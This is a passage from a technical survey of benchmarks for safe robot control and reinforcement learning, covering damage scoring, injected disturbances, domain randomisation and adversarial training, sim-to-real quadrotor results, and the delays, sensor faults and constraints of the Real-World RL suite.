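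The threshold $E$ is the load the part can take unharmed, $\Lambda$ is how fast damage builds up beyond it, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the sensitivity to knocks and to squeezing. Fragile objects get a low threshold and a high rate. Thermal and fluid damage grow in the same way, thermal damage with the number of degrees outside a tolerated range and fluid damage with the amount of liquid touching a part. Health doesn't affect the simulated physics, so a glass at zero health still behaves like a whole glass.

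The benchmark has 32 tasks across two simulators, and most of the tasks allow both a quick, damaging shortcut and a gentler solution. Balaji and colleagues ran GR00T, an Nvidia model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot commands, without training it further on these tasks. It opened a microwave door in 92% of trials, but without damage in only 4%. The figures were 88% and 8% for turning on a stove, and 60% and 0% for lighting wood. GR00T would have scored highly on the first two tasks if the benchmark had measured only completion.

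Those percentages follow a zero-violation rule, under which any damage disqualifies a trial. In experiments on learning from human demonstrations, Balaji and colleagues instead allowed each object to lose up to 5 points of health. One policy wiped a countertop in every trial, but only 35% of the trials stayed within that allowance. Balaji and colleagues also show how to use total damage as the cost in a CMDP. This replaces the hand-written cost with simulated damage, but someone still has to choose between a hard limit and a budget.

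The damage signal also helped in training. Balaji and colleagues discarded demonstrations in which any object's health fell below 95, trained a policy on the rest, and moved it to a physical Franka arm. The arm had to put a cereal box on a shelf beside fragile objects and pour water near a laptop. In 20 trials, it toppled something fragile or spilled water on the laptop 3 times, against 15 times for a policy whose training ignored damage. That is a large difference, though the sample is small. The two policies completed about the same number of trials, 15 and 14 respectively. Filtering may not explain all of the difference in damage, since the safer policy could also draw on demonstrations from people who had watched live health bars while steering the robot.

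The formulas are approximations, and a person still has to set the thresholds and rates for each object, though Balaji and colleagues think language models could do most of this work. The health score also doesn't measure hazards that leave the objects intact. For example, a robot loses no points for putting a hot pan within a child's reach if the pan and the table can withstand the heat.

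## Disturbances and uncertain parameters in the simulator

Even when a controller's limits are specified exactly, it can break them if the robot is heavier or its motors are weaker than in the controller's model, or if there is wind. In safe-control-gym, an experimenter can create such mismatches on purpose, because the simulated robot and the controller's model are separate. A configuration file records the settings so that another laboratory can repeat the test.

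### What safe-control-gym can inject

The one-dimensional quadrotor has a place for almost every imperfection that Yuan and colleagues provide:

$$\ddot{z} = \frac{T + d + w}{m} - g, \qquad y = (z + v_1,\ \dot{z} + v_2)$$

Here $T$ is the thrust the controller commands, $d$ is the error in carrying out that command, $w$ is an external force, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are errors in the measured height and velocity.

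| Imperfection | Where it enters | Real defect |
|---|---|---|
| Random initial state | starting values of $z$ and $\dot{z}$ | a rough take-off, or a handover in mid-flight |
| Random inertial parameters | $m$ (also $I_{yy}$ for the 2D quadrotor; both masses and the pole length for the cart-pole) | a payload, a different battery, a poor measurement |
| Disturbance on the command | $d$ | a chipped propeller, an erratic motor driver |
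| Disturbance on the measurement | $v_1$, $v_2$ | sensor noise, bad calibration, a tracking glitch |
| External force | $w$ | wind, a push, or an adversary |

Randomizing the initial state doesn't change the simulated physics, so it only tests whether the controller works from different starting points. It can also start the drone in an unrecoverable state, so a violation is not always caused by the controller.

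In safe-control-gym, the experimenter can add white noise, a step or an impulse to commands and measurements. White noise is a fresh random error at every time step, so it tends to cancel out over time. A step is a constant error that begins at some moment and stays, like the lost lift from a chipped propeller. An impulse is a single short kick. The same shape can have different consequences depending on where it enters. Feedback can correct a step in the command because the controller detects the drone sinking. But if the height sensor reads 10 centimetres too high, the controller will hold the drone 10 centimetres too low and detect no error. Real sensor errors often fall between these shapes. *Aerial Gym Simulator* (Kulkarni, Rehberg and Alexis, 2025) adds white noise to its simulated motion sensor, along with a bias that drifts by a small random amount at each step. Safe-control-gym's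 list of disturbances does not include delays.

In one dimension, a weak motor and a downdraught have the same effect because $d$ and $w$ appear only as a sum. This is no longer true once the drone can tilt. A sideways gust adds directly to $\ddot{x}$, and the drone can resist it only by first leaning into the wind.

Randomising the mass $m$ reproduces only some of the effects of a real payload. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests real quadrotors carrying up to 25% of their own mass, which a random $m$ represents well. It also tests a weight at the end of one arm, which shifts the centre of gravity, a quantity that safe-control-gym does not randomise. In a third test, the weight hangs below the drone and swings, so an experimenter would have to imitate it with a changing external force.

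### A mass error of 10%

Suppose the one-dimensional quadrotor is 10% heavier than its controller assumes. Write $\hat{m}$ for the assumed mass, so that the true mass is $m = 1.1\,\hat{m}$. If the controller simply sends the thrust that should make the drone hover, $T = \hat{m}g$, then

$$\ddot{z} = \frac{\hat{m}g}{1.1\,\hat{m}} - g \approx -0.89\ \text{m/s}^2$$

and the drone falls about 0.11 metres in the first half second.

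Now add feedback. Let $e = z^{\text{ref}} - z$ be the distance below the target height, and let the controller command

$$T = \hat{m}\,(g + 4e - k_d\,\dot{z})$$

with a position gain of 4 per second squared and a damping gain $k_d$. The drone stops sinking when thrust equals its true weight. At that point $\dot{z}=0$, so the damping has no influence, and

$$4e = 0.1\,g \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx 0.25\ \text{m}$$

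The drone needs extra thrust to hold its height, but this controller supplies it only while there is an error. If the drone must stay within 0.2 metres of its target, it will exceed that limit and stay beyond it. With $k_d = 4$ per second, starting at rest on target, it crosses the limit after about 1.5 seconds.

Raising the position gain above 4.9 would bring the final offset under 0.2 metres, but a higher gain also amplifies sensor noise and makes the controller less tolerant of motor lag. Integral action, the part of PID that responds to accumulated error, removes the offset because it keeps growing until it supplies the missing thrust, but it must act fast enough to keep the drone within the 0.2-metre limit. With an integral gain of 2 per second cubed, the drone sinks about 0.18 metres and then recovers. With a gain of 0.5, it sinks 0.22 metres before recovering, which breaks the limit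 even though the final offset is zero.

A learned model can also remove the offset. Each measurement of thrust and acceleration gives an estimate of the mass, $m = T/(\ddot{z}+g)$. GP-MPC instead learns its model's whole error, which at nominal hover thrust is the same −0.89 m/s². Once its predictions include this error, it commands the right thrust without first needing a tracking error.

Lee, Rathod and colleagues (2025), in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, tested policies on a 1.7-kilogram drone whose motors delivered less thrust than bench tests had predicted. The drone needed a thrust command of about 1.15 times its weight to hover. A policy trained with fixed gravity commanded thrust exactly equal to the drone's weight, and the drone quickly lost altitude. They trained another policy with a different strength of gravity in each trial,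 so it had to learn to set thrust based on the drone's velocity. This policy raised the command to as much as 1.3 times the drone's weight, and the drone climbed and held its position at the target.

### Random, bounded and worst-case uncertainty

An experimenter who knows only that the mass is uncertain must make an assumption about it, and that assumption limits what a test can prove.

With random uncertainty, the mass follows a probability distribution. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 10% below to 10% above the assumed value. In the example above, the final offset is proportional to the mass error, so it averages about 0.12 metres. That average is well inside the limit, but the drone still ends up outside it in about 18% of trials. A random test supports claims about averages and frequencies, and only for the distribution the experimenter chose.

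With bounded uncertainty, the experimenter assumes that the error never exceeds 10%, but not that some values are more likely than others. An engineer can then prove that a position gain above 4.9 keeps the final offset within 0.2 metres for every mass in the range. The strongest level that Brunke and colleagues distinguish, a guarantee at every step, normally needs such a bound. Gaussian noise has no bound, so a rare burst could be too strong for any controller with limited thrust to correct.

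Worst-case analysis looks for the most harmful member of the bounded set. Here that is easy because the offset is largest at the ends of the range. A gust that can change at every step has far too many possible forms to check, so researchers often train a second neural network to find a harmful one. Finding a gust that makes the drone crash proves that the controller is vulnerable, but if the network finds none, a better search might still succeed.

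### Domain randomisation and adversarial training

The same two ways of thinking, average and worst case, give two ways of training a more tolerant policy. Domain randomisation draws new physical parameters $\xi$, such as mass and friction, for each training trial, and maximises the average reward:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k r(x_k,u_k)\ \Big|\ \xi\right]\right]$$

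Domain randomisation is simple to run, but the designer has to name the uncertain parameters and choose their ranges. It also optimises average performance, so the policy can score well by giving up performance in the hard cases.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to avoid listing every parameter that might be wrong. Their method, RARL, rests on the observation that a modelling error acts like an extra force. The heavy quadrotor shows this. If its true mass is $\hat{m}+\Delta$, its equation of motion becomes

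$$\hat{m}\ddot{z} = T - \hat{m}g - \Delta\,(\ddot{z}+g)$$

which describes a drone of the assumed mass with something pulling it down. RARL trains an adversary to apply such forces. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's, and the two take turns: the robot's policy improves while the adversary stays fixed, then the adversary improves against the new policy. On a cart-pole, the adversary learned to push a leaning pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, it pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so that the cart had to speed up to save the pole and risked running out of track.

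Policies trained against an adversary kept more of their reward when Pinto and colleagues changed the mass or friction of simulated robots. The experimenter still has to set the adversary's strength, since too strong an adversary makes the task impossible. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary can also learn faster than the robot and destabilise training. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that most such methods assume the set of disturbances is well chosen. If it isn't, the adversary may pick conditions that the robot would never meet.

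A single adversary is also too predictable. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot walking east while an adversary plays the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may topple when the wind stops or turns. Their method, RAP, trains several adversaries and picks one at random for each trial. Each adds its own command to the robot's:

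$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{i}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k r(x_k,\ u_k + \alpha\,\nu_i(x_k))\right]$$

where $\nu_i$ is the chosen adversary and $\alpha$ its strength. Policies trained against one adversary scored well against that adversary and badly against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against three held up against both.

Vinitsky and colleagues also compared RAP with domain randomisation on simulated running robots with altered friction and mass. For a one-legged hopper, domain randomisation achieved an average reward of 1,636 on the final tests, compared with 1,598 for training with three adversaries, 913 with one adversary and 472 for plain PPO. On the two-legged Half-Cheetah, training with five adversaries achieved 6,406, plain PPO 5,592 and domain randomisation only 3,656. Domain randomisation did worse than plain PPO even on the range of conditions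 it had trained on, because the policy had specialised in low friction and did poorly in other conditions. When they moved the friction range upwards, domain randomisation scored highest. A poorly chosen range can therefore leave a policy less robust than one trained without randomisation.

### The robustness test on the cart-pole

Yuan and colleagues compared five controllers on cart-pole stabilisation: LQR, GP-MPC, plain PPO, PPO trained with random pole lengths, and RAP. They varied the pole's length in one test and added increasingly strong white noise to the force on the cart in the other.

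Changing the pole length hurt the model-free policies most. Training with random lengths made PPO more robust. RAP was less robust to a wrong length than to noise. LQR and GP-MPC appeared less affected. Yuan and colleagues suggest this may be because even an inexact model helps a controller generalise to similar robots.

RAP was robust to input noise, as expected from its training. Yuan and colleagues judge LQR and GP-MPC no less resilient to this noise than PPO or RAP, but they note that GP-MPC may have been at a disadvantage because they ran it at a lower control frequency to save computing time, which let noise accumulate between corrections.

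The cart-pole's equations may explain why training against disturbed commands did not prepare RAP for a different pole. RAP's adversary pushes the cart, and can move the pole only by accelerating the cart under it. When the cart stands still, the pole's angular acceleration at small angles is $3g\theta/4l$, so halving the pole's length doubles it. No push on the cart can reproduce that without also moving the cart in a way that a shorter pole would not. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary acting through the commands can represent only some changes in the physics.

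Training against one kind of disturbance sometimes protects against another. RAP helped the hopper cope with altered friction, and *Taming the Adversary* reports that training against forces also helped when the mass was wrong, most clearly on a double pendulum. But a robustness score for one kind of disturbance is weak evidence about another, so a benchmark has to test each separately.

### Which imperfections matter in flight

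A simulator can inject any of these errors at any size, but finding out which ones affect a real drone takes flight data. For *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026) collected such data on a new version of the Crazyflie with stronger motors. They measured its thrust on a test stand and its motor response in flight, then fitted the remaining parameters by hand until simulated and measured motion agreed.

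To check the model, they recorded the motor commands from two manoeuvres they had not used for fitting and replayed them in 4,096 simulated drones, whose parameters differed from the measured ones by at most 2%. The simulation captured the drone's behaviour for about 200 milliseconds and then diverged from it. Small errors in the centre of gravity had an especially large effect. The divergence is less serious in flight, where a controller receives new measurements long before 200 milliseconds are up. For comparison, Gräfe and colleagues replayed flights of the older Crazyflie in PyBullet-drones, a simulator that shares its physics engine and some of its authors with safe-control-gym. The rotation rates predicted by PyBullet-drones were much further from the measurements.

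They then trained policies in simulation to set the four motor commands directly, and flew them without further training. At full strength, randomisation varied the mass by up to 10%, the inertia, motor response and thrust by up to 20%, and the centre of gravity by up to a centimetre. In a hover test, the drone's average distance from its target was as follows.

| Controller | Average distance (mm) |
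|---|---|
| Learned, no randomisation | 285 |
| Learned, half strength | 100 |
| Learned, full strength | 43 |
| Learned, one and a half times full strength | 71 |
| PID from the drone's firmware | 28 |
| Mellinger controller from the firmware | 55 |

Even without randomisation, the drone flew level and stable. It lost accuracy mainly in height, which Gräfe and colleagues attribute to slight errors in mass and thrust. The worked example has the same kind of offset, and the real drone's, at 285 millimetres, would have broken the example's 0.2-metre limit. Gräfe and colleagues suggest that a constant correction to the motor commands might have fixed it without randomisation. Too much randomisation also made performance worse, as the policy at the highest setting hovered less accurately and sent motor commands that varied almost three times as much. The best learned policy still hovered less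 accurately than the PID controller.

In *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) judged randomisation less favourably. A "zero-shot" policy goes from simulator to robot with no further training. They measured four parameters of an older Crazyflie, then trained policies with one parameter at a time either deliberately set wrong or randomised. They flew each policy along a figure of eight at up to 1.6 metres per second. The table gives the average tracking error in centimetres.

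| Parameter altered | Measured value | Measured, randomised ±10% | Measured, randomised ±30% | 30% too high | 30% too high, randomised ±30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 2.8 | 4.1 | 6.6 | failed | failed |
| Inertia | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Motor time constant | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Thrust coefficient | 2.8 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 10.7 | 3.5 |

Chen and colleagues found that randomising a well-measured parameter always increased the error. Randomisation helped only when the thrust coefficient was wrong, cutting the error by two thirds. When the mass was wrong, the drone failed with or without randomisation. Getting inertia or motor response wrong by 30% mattered much less. They recommend measuring parameters where possible and randomising only sensitive ones that can't be measured accurately.

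The two sets of flights conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues scored only horizontal error, so their results would not show the loss of height that dominated in the other experiments unless a flight failed. Their policy also commanded total thrust and rotation rates and left the individual motors to a conventional onboard controller, which absorbs some of the modelling error. The policies of Gräfe and colleagues had no such controller. Lee and colleagues left even more to conventional control. They trained their policy on a drone simplified to a moving point and ran it on top of a conventional attitude controller, and it flew 589 metres outdoors in 20 flights without a collision. The accuracy a simulator needs therefore depends on how much of the control task the policy takes over.

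### What common benchmarks leave out

Some real effects don't fit any entry on safe-control-gym's list, including motor lag, which the benchmark's equations omit. Gräfe and colleagues measured a time constant of 50 milliseconds, which means that a rotor makes only 63% of the commanded change in speed in that time. By then, a controller running at 50 commands per second has sent two more. Adding noise to the commands can't reproduce this effect, because lag depends on the controller's recent commands. Chen and colleagues found low sensitivity to errors in the size of the lag, but all their simulations included lag, so their result doesn't show that a simulator can ignore it. Newer drone simulators differ in how they handle lag. Aerial Gym has separate time constants for rotors speeding up and slowing down. The most detailed of the four flight models in *DiffAero* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues,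 2025) includes air drag but has no equation for rotor speed.

Battery voltage drops under load and also falls slowly over a flight. Firmware can compensate by driving the motors harder, until they reach full power. Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026), in *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, built both effects into a simulator for the Crazyflie Brushless and used it to train three kinds of policy. One kept the default thrust limit, one had a higher limit, and one had the higher limit and also received the battery voltage as an input. When the real drone flew a circle of one metre radius at 3.36 metres per second, all three had errors of about 4 centimetres. At 3.84 metres per second, the errors were 14.3, 8.5 and 7.2 centimetres respectively. At 4.08, the policy with the higher limit but no voltage reading tracked worse than the one with the default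 limit, while the one that received the voltage still tracked best. Voltage thus matters mostly when a drone flies near its thrust limit. All three policies trained with the battery model, so these flights show the value of observing the voltage, but not how much worse the policies would have flown if trained without the model. Even with the battery model, errors on the circle were larger on the real drone than in simulation.

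Aerodynamics is the hardest part to model. Gräfe and colleagues left it out and judge that this is acceptable up to about 3 metres per second. Even at low speeds, however, a rotor gains extra lift close to the floor because the surface obstructs the air it pushes down. This is called ground effect. Safe-control-gym's equations leave it out, so a given thrust command produces the same lift at any height. A drone that learned to land or fly just above a minimum altitude with those equations would get extra lift on hardware that it had not trained with, close to its height limit. An experimenter could add this lift as an external force, but the force would have to grow as the drone descends, unlike a fixed gust or random noise.

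## Delays, faulty sensors and drifting dynamics in the Real-World RL suite

Safe-control-gym can give a drone the wrong mass or a gust of wind, but its measurements always arrive on time and its sensors never freeze. The Real-World RL suite, which researchers at Google and DeepMind published in 2020, adds these faults to standard simulated robots. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, built it around nine difficulties that, in their experience, kept reinforcement learning (RL) out of real installations:

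1. learning from few trials, because real machines are slow, fragile or expensive
2. delays in commands, measurements or rewards
3. large numbers of sensors and motors
4. limits that the system should rarely or never cross
5. conditions that no sensor reports, such as wear, or that change over time
6. rewards that combine several goals or describe them badly
7. computing each command quickly enough
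8. learning only from logs that another controller recorded
9. explaining the policy to the people who operate the system

The suite implements all of these except the last as options on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine. The eight tasks use a cart-pole, a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested two RL algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. Both train a critic that predicts the whole distribution of future reward instead of only its average. D4PG's policy gives one command for each observation, while DMPO's draws its command from a probability distribution. They trained both on four tasks (cart-pole swing-up, and walking with each of the other robots) for 30,000 trials with five random seeds, and averaged the scores from the last 100 trials. In most experiments the fault was present throughout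 training, so the scores show how much of a fault an agent can learn to tolerate. This is a more lenient test than moving a policy from a clean simulator to a faulty robot.

### Late commands and late measurements

The suite creates delays with a buffer between the agent and the simulator. With an action delay of $n$ steps, the simulator carries out the command that the agent sent $n$ steps ago. With an observation delay, the agent receives a measurement that is $n$ steps old, and with a reward delay, it receives the reward $n$ steps late.

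A small example shows why this is dangerous. A cart rests 1 metre to the right of its target, and at every step the controller moves it by half the measured distance. Without delay, the distance shrinks from 1 metre to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If the measurements are three steps old, the position $x$ follows

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.5\,x_{k-3}$$

The controller's first four readings all show the cart at 1 metre, so it makes four moves of half a metre and sends the cart 1 metre past the target. By the time a reading first shows the cart on the left, the cart is 1.25 metres past the target. The controller then overcorrects, and the cart swings out to 1.5 metres on the right, then 1.78 metres on the left, and the swings keep growing.

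For a loop that corrects continuously, the swings die out only if the gain multiplied by the delay is below $\pi/2$ (about 1.57). This is a special case of a theorem by Hayes, which *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) applies to feedback in biology. In the example, correcting once per step adds about half a step of delay, so the product is $0.5 \times 3.5 = 1.75$, which is too high. If the measurements were two steps old, the product would be 1.25 and the cart would settle. The cart would also settle with the three-step delay if the controller corrected only 20% of the distance at each step, but it would move more slowly and still overshoot by about 21 centimetres.

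Delay also makes it harder to keep a robot within a limit. If a drone is climbing at 2 metres per second and its measurements are 60 milliseconds old (three steps at 50 commands a second), it is 12 centimetres higher than its latest reading. It can therefore be above its height limit while the reading is still below it.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested action and observation delays of up to 20 steps, and both algorithms performed worse as the delay grew. The two kinds of delay had similar effects, as one would expect, since both add the same number of steps between an event and the response to it. Reward delay did the least harm. On most tasks, performance dropped significantly only at delays of around 100 steps, though on the humanoid it dropped much sooner. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest that an agent can still credit a late reward to the action that earned it. Also, a trained policy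 does not use rewards to choose its commands, so a late reward can disrupt learning but can't make a robot oscillate.

A slow computer causes two problems, and a model predictive control (MPC) solver can cause both. Commands that take a long time to compute arrive late, which the suite reproduces with an action delay. If the computer can process only some of the measurements, the robot has to repeat its last command, so the suite also lets the experimenter hold each command for up to 20 steps. Longer repetition generally lowered scores, but it lowered the quadruped's less than those of the cart-pole and the walker. The quadruped has more motors to coordinate, but it probably did better because a four-legged robot is naturally stable.

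### Remembering and predicting through a delay

The agents in these experiments had no special protection against delay. *Mind the Execution Gap* (2026) groups the remedies into three types: adding the pending commands to the agent's input, predicting the present state, and handling delays that vary.

If a measurement is $\Delta$ steps old, Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, write the extended input as

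$$(s_{t-\Delta},\ a_{t-\Delta},\ a_{t-\Delta+1},\ \dots,\ a_{t-1})$$

where $s_{t-\Delta}$ is the last state the agent has seen and the $a$'s are its commands since then. This contains everything the agent can know about the present, so ordinary RL algorithms work on it again. The drawback is that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the delay. With five possible commands, each old state comes with 125 command histories after 3 steps and about 95 trillion after 20.

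A predictor condenses the history into an estimate of the present state. In the cart example, the last reading may be 1 metre, and the cart may have moved 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 metres to the left since then. The controller can calculate that the cart is now 0.125 metres from the target, and if it corrects half of that distance, the cart moves exactly as it would without delay. Many histories lead to the same present state, so Lee, Kim and Han train the agent to treat such histories alike. In MuJoCo tests, their method beat strong methods that add past commands to the input, especially when delays were long.

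Prediction requires a good model, and errors accumulate over the length of the delay. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) trained agents with predictors on recorded data and tested them with delays of 4, 8 and 16 steps. Between the shortest and longest delays, the normalised score fell from 111 to 98 in one setting and from 49 to 3 in another.

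The suite's delays are constant within a task, but network delays vary. An engineer can make a varying delay constant by holding every measurement until the longest possible delay has passed, but the controller then always acts on information that old. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) tests methods with random delays of up to 5, 10 and 20 steps. Delays of this length are realistic for remote control. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026) used total delays between 90 and 290 milliseconds, both in simulation and on a physical robot. At 50 commands a second, that would be about 5 to 15 steps.

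### Sensors that freeze or drop out

Like safe-control-gym, the suite can add Gaussian noise to every command and measurement, but it also simulates two sensor faults. A stuck sensor keeps reporting its last value, and a dropped sensor reports zero. The experimenter sets how likely each reading is to fail at any step and how long the failure lasts. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tried probabilities from 1% to 70% and durations from 1 to 50 steps.

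Both faults significantly reduced the final scores. At low levels, stuck sensors did less harm than dropped ones, which read zero. A value that froze one step ago is still nearly correct, whereas a zero can be wrong but plausible, making a cart near the end of its track appear to be at the centre. After 50 steps, the frozen value may be just as misleading. The measurements include no direct signal that a sensor has failed. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest policies with memory, which could detect, for example, that a reading has stopped changing while the robot is moving.

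### Physics that changes between trials

The suite can also change the robot's physical parameters. For the cart-pole, these are the pole's length, the pole's mass, and the damping of the hinge and slider. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues first trained D4PG on unchanged robots, then altered one parameter at a time without further training. In many cases, the policy failed completely.

They then trained new agents while the parameters changed, at four levels of difficulty. The cart-pole's normal pole length is 1.0 in the suite's units.

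| Level | Shortest pole | Longest pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

In one version, each trial drew a new length at random from the range, which is domain randomisation. In the other, the length grew by small random amounts from trial to trial until it reached the upper limit, then returned to the lower one. This cycle imitates a machine that wears out until someone repairs it, and it gives an agent a chance to adapt because the next trial resembles the last. Wider ranges slowed learning in both versions.

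The suite offers other schedules, including a random walk and a one-way drift that stops at a limit. All of them update the robot only between trials, so they can represent a joint that loosens over weeks but not a battery that weakens during a flight.

### Constraints that the agents ignored

Each robot has a set of safety constraints, which the suite reports at every step as true or false. The cart-pole has three:

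- the cart stays between two points on its track, $x_l < x < x_r$
- the cart's acceleration stays below a maximum, $\ddot{x} < A_{\max}$
- the pole turns slowly when it is nearly upright, $|\theta| > \theta_L$ or $\dot{\theta} < \dot{\theta}_V$

The last constraint allows the pole to swing fast on its way up but not through the balancing position. The other robots have limits on joint angles, joint speeds, falls and contact forces. A safety coefficient between 0 and 1 sets how strict the constraints are. Lower values make them stricter, and values close to 0 probably make the task impossible.

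Dulac-Arnold and colleagues counted violations at several values of the coefficient for agents that ignored the constraints. The counts rose as the limits tightened. They show how often ordinary RL violates constraints it isn't trained to satisfy, but they don't test any safe RL method. The cart-pole broke its limits more often while swinging the pole up than while balancing it.

A separate experiment gave the agents a reason to comply, by mixing the task reward $r_b$ with the number of satisfied constraints $r_c$:

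$$r_m = (1-\alpha)\,r_b + \alpha\,r_c$$

As $\alpha$ increased, the agents soon took the constraints into account, but too much weight on them quickly reduced task performance. This can happen with the cart-pole because a cart standing still at the centre of its track, with the pole hanging down, satisfies all three constraints without balancing the pole. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call the mixture of reward and constraints naive and prefer methods that treat the two separately, which the suite supports through the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

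### All the faults at once

Real systems usually have several of these problems together, so the suite includes a combined benchmark with three levels.

| Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action delay (steps) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Observation delay (steps) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Reward delay (steps) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Action repetition (steps) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of noise on commands and measurements | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
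| Stuck sensors (chance, duration in steps) | 1%, 1 | 5%, 5 | 10%, 10 |
| Dropped sensors (chance, duration in steps) | 1%, 1 | 5%, 5 | 10%, 10 |
| Length of the cart-pole's pole | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.5–2.3 |
| Meaningless extra measurements | 10 | 20 | 50 |

The scores below are average rewards per trial, out of a possible 1,000. Each cell gives D4PG first, then DMPO.

| Level | Cart-pole | Walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
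|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 860 / 859 | 983 / 978 | 999 / 998 | 934 / 788 |
| Easy | 482 / 464 | 514 / 474 | 788 / 568 | 103 / 1 |
| Medium | 175 / 156 | 75 / 65 | 268 / 180 | 1 / 1 |
| Hard | 108 / 138 | 60 / 63 | 281 / 145 | 1 / 1 |

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues chose easy settings at which the agents still performed close to their best with one fault at a time. Combining these settings roughly halved the scores on the cart-pole and the walker. Part of the reason may be that the delays add up. Three steps of action delay and three of observation delay put the loop six steps behind. At that delay, the controller in the cart example could correct at most about 24% of the distance per step without the swings growing, compared with 44% at three steps.

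Because the levels are based on what the agents could tolerate, "easy" doesn't mean typical of a mildly faulty robot. The size of the change also differs between robots. The cart-pole's pole varies by at most 10%, but the humanoid's joint damping ranges from 0.6 to 0.8, against a listed default of 0.1. The combined benchmark measures robustness but leaves out the safety constraints, so an agent could score well on it while breaking every safety limit in the suite.

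### Safe methods on altered robots

Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) later combined constraints with altered physics in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. They trained agents to satisfy a constraint under the worst of several possible dynamics. One of their tasks limited the speed of a nearly upright pole while the pole's length changed.

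In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) measured how much such training helps. They used five of the suite's tasks and allowed a robot up to 100 unsafe steps in each 1,000-step trial. After training, they tested the policies on robots with altered parameters.

Their own method, OTP, changes the agent's memory instead of the simulated robot. Suppose the agent has recorded that a cart moved 10 centimetres in one step. A second neural network alters the record by about 2%, perhaps to 10.2 centimetres, in the direction it estimates to be worse for reward or safety. The critics learn from the altered record, so the policy becomes more cautious without any extra disturbance during training.

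| Training method | Constraint satisfied | Relative reward | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe RL | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation of the parameter tested | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation of a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary acting 5% of the time | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Adversary acting 10% of the time | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| OTP | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |

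Standard safe RL met its safety constraint in only about half of the cases, although it was trained specifically to do so. Domain randomisation earned the most reward but was less safe than OTP or the adversaries, probably because it optimises average performance across many robots. When it randomised the wrong parameter, it barely improved safety. The stronger adversary matched OTP on safety, but its interventions caused extra constraint violations during training, which would matter if training took place on a real robot.

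*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) addresses that situation with a method called SOOPER, which starts with a cautious policy trained in an inaccurate simulator or on old data. While learning on the true system, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the trial to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. If the total would reach the budget, the cautious policy takes over. On five tasks drawn from the Real-World RL suite, Safety Gym and a simulated race car, SOOPER stayed within its constraints throughout training. It also learned on a physical remote-controlled car that received 60 commands a second, with delays in its actuators and in the motion-capture system that measured its position. Over five runs on the car, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward while satisfying the constraint.

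These results are real progress on altered dynamics, but none of the three methods was tested on the suite's combined settings. They don't show how well a safe policy would stay within its limits if measurements also arrived late and sensors dropped out.

### Newer suites with the same design

*RRLS* (2024) focuses on uncertain physics in continuous control tasks. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers more than sixty tasks and can disturb the agent's observations, rewards, commands and surroundings, at random or through an adversary. PPO's performance on a simulated running robot fell quickly as noise increased, and further when the agent had not trained with the noise.

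Robust Gymnasium also includes safety tasks, and it can corrupt the cost signal so that an agent misjudges its own safety violations. On a two-legged walker, the safe RL algorithm CRPO deteriorated quickly when either the commands or the cost signal were noisy. A related algorithm, PCRPO, was less affected and even performed better with noise than without it. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that some disturbance during training can help.

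*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) tests learning on robots that suffer damage from one task to the next while their speed limit stays the same. A damaged robot with a poor policy can look safe under this limit, because it hardly moves and so usually doesn't violate it.

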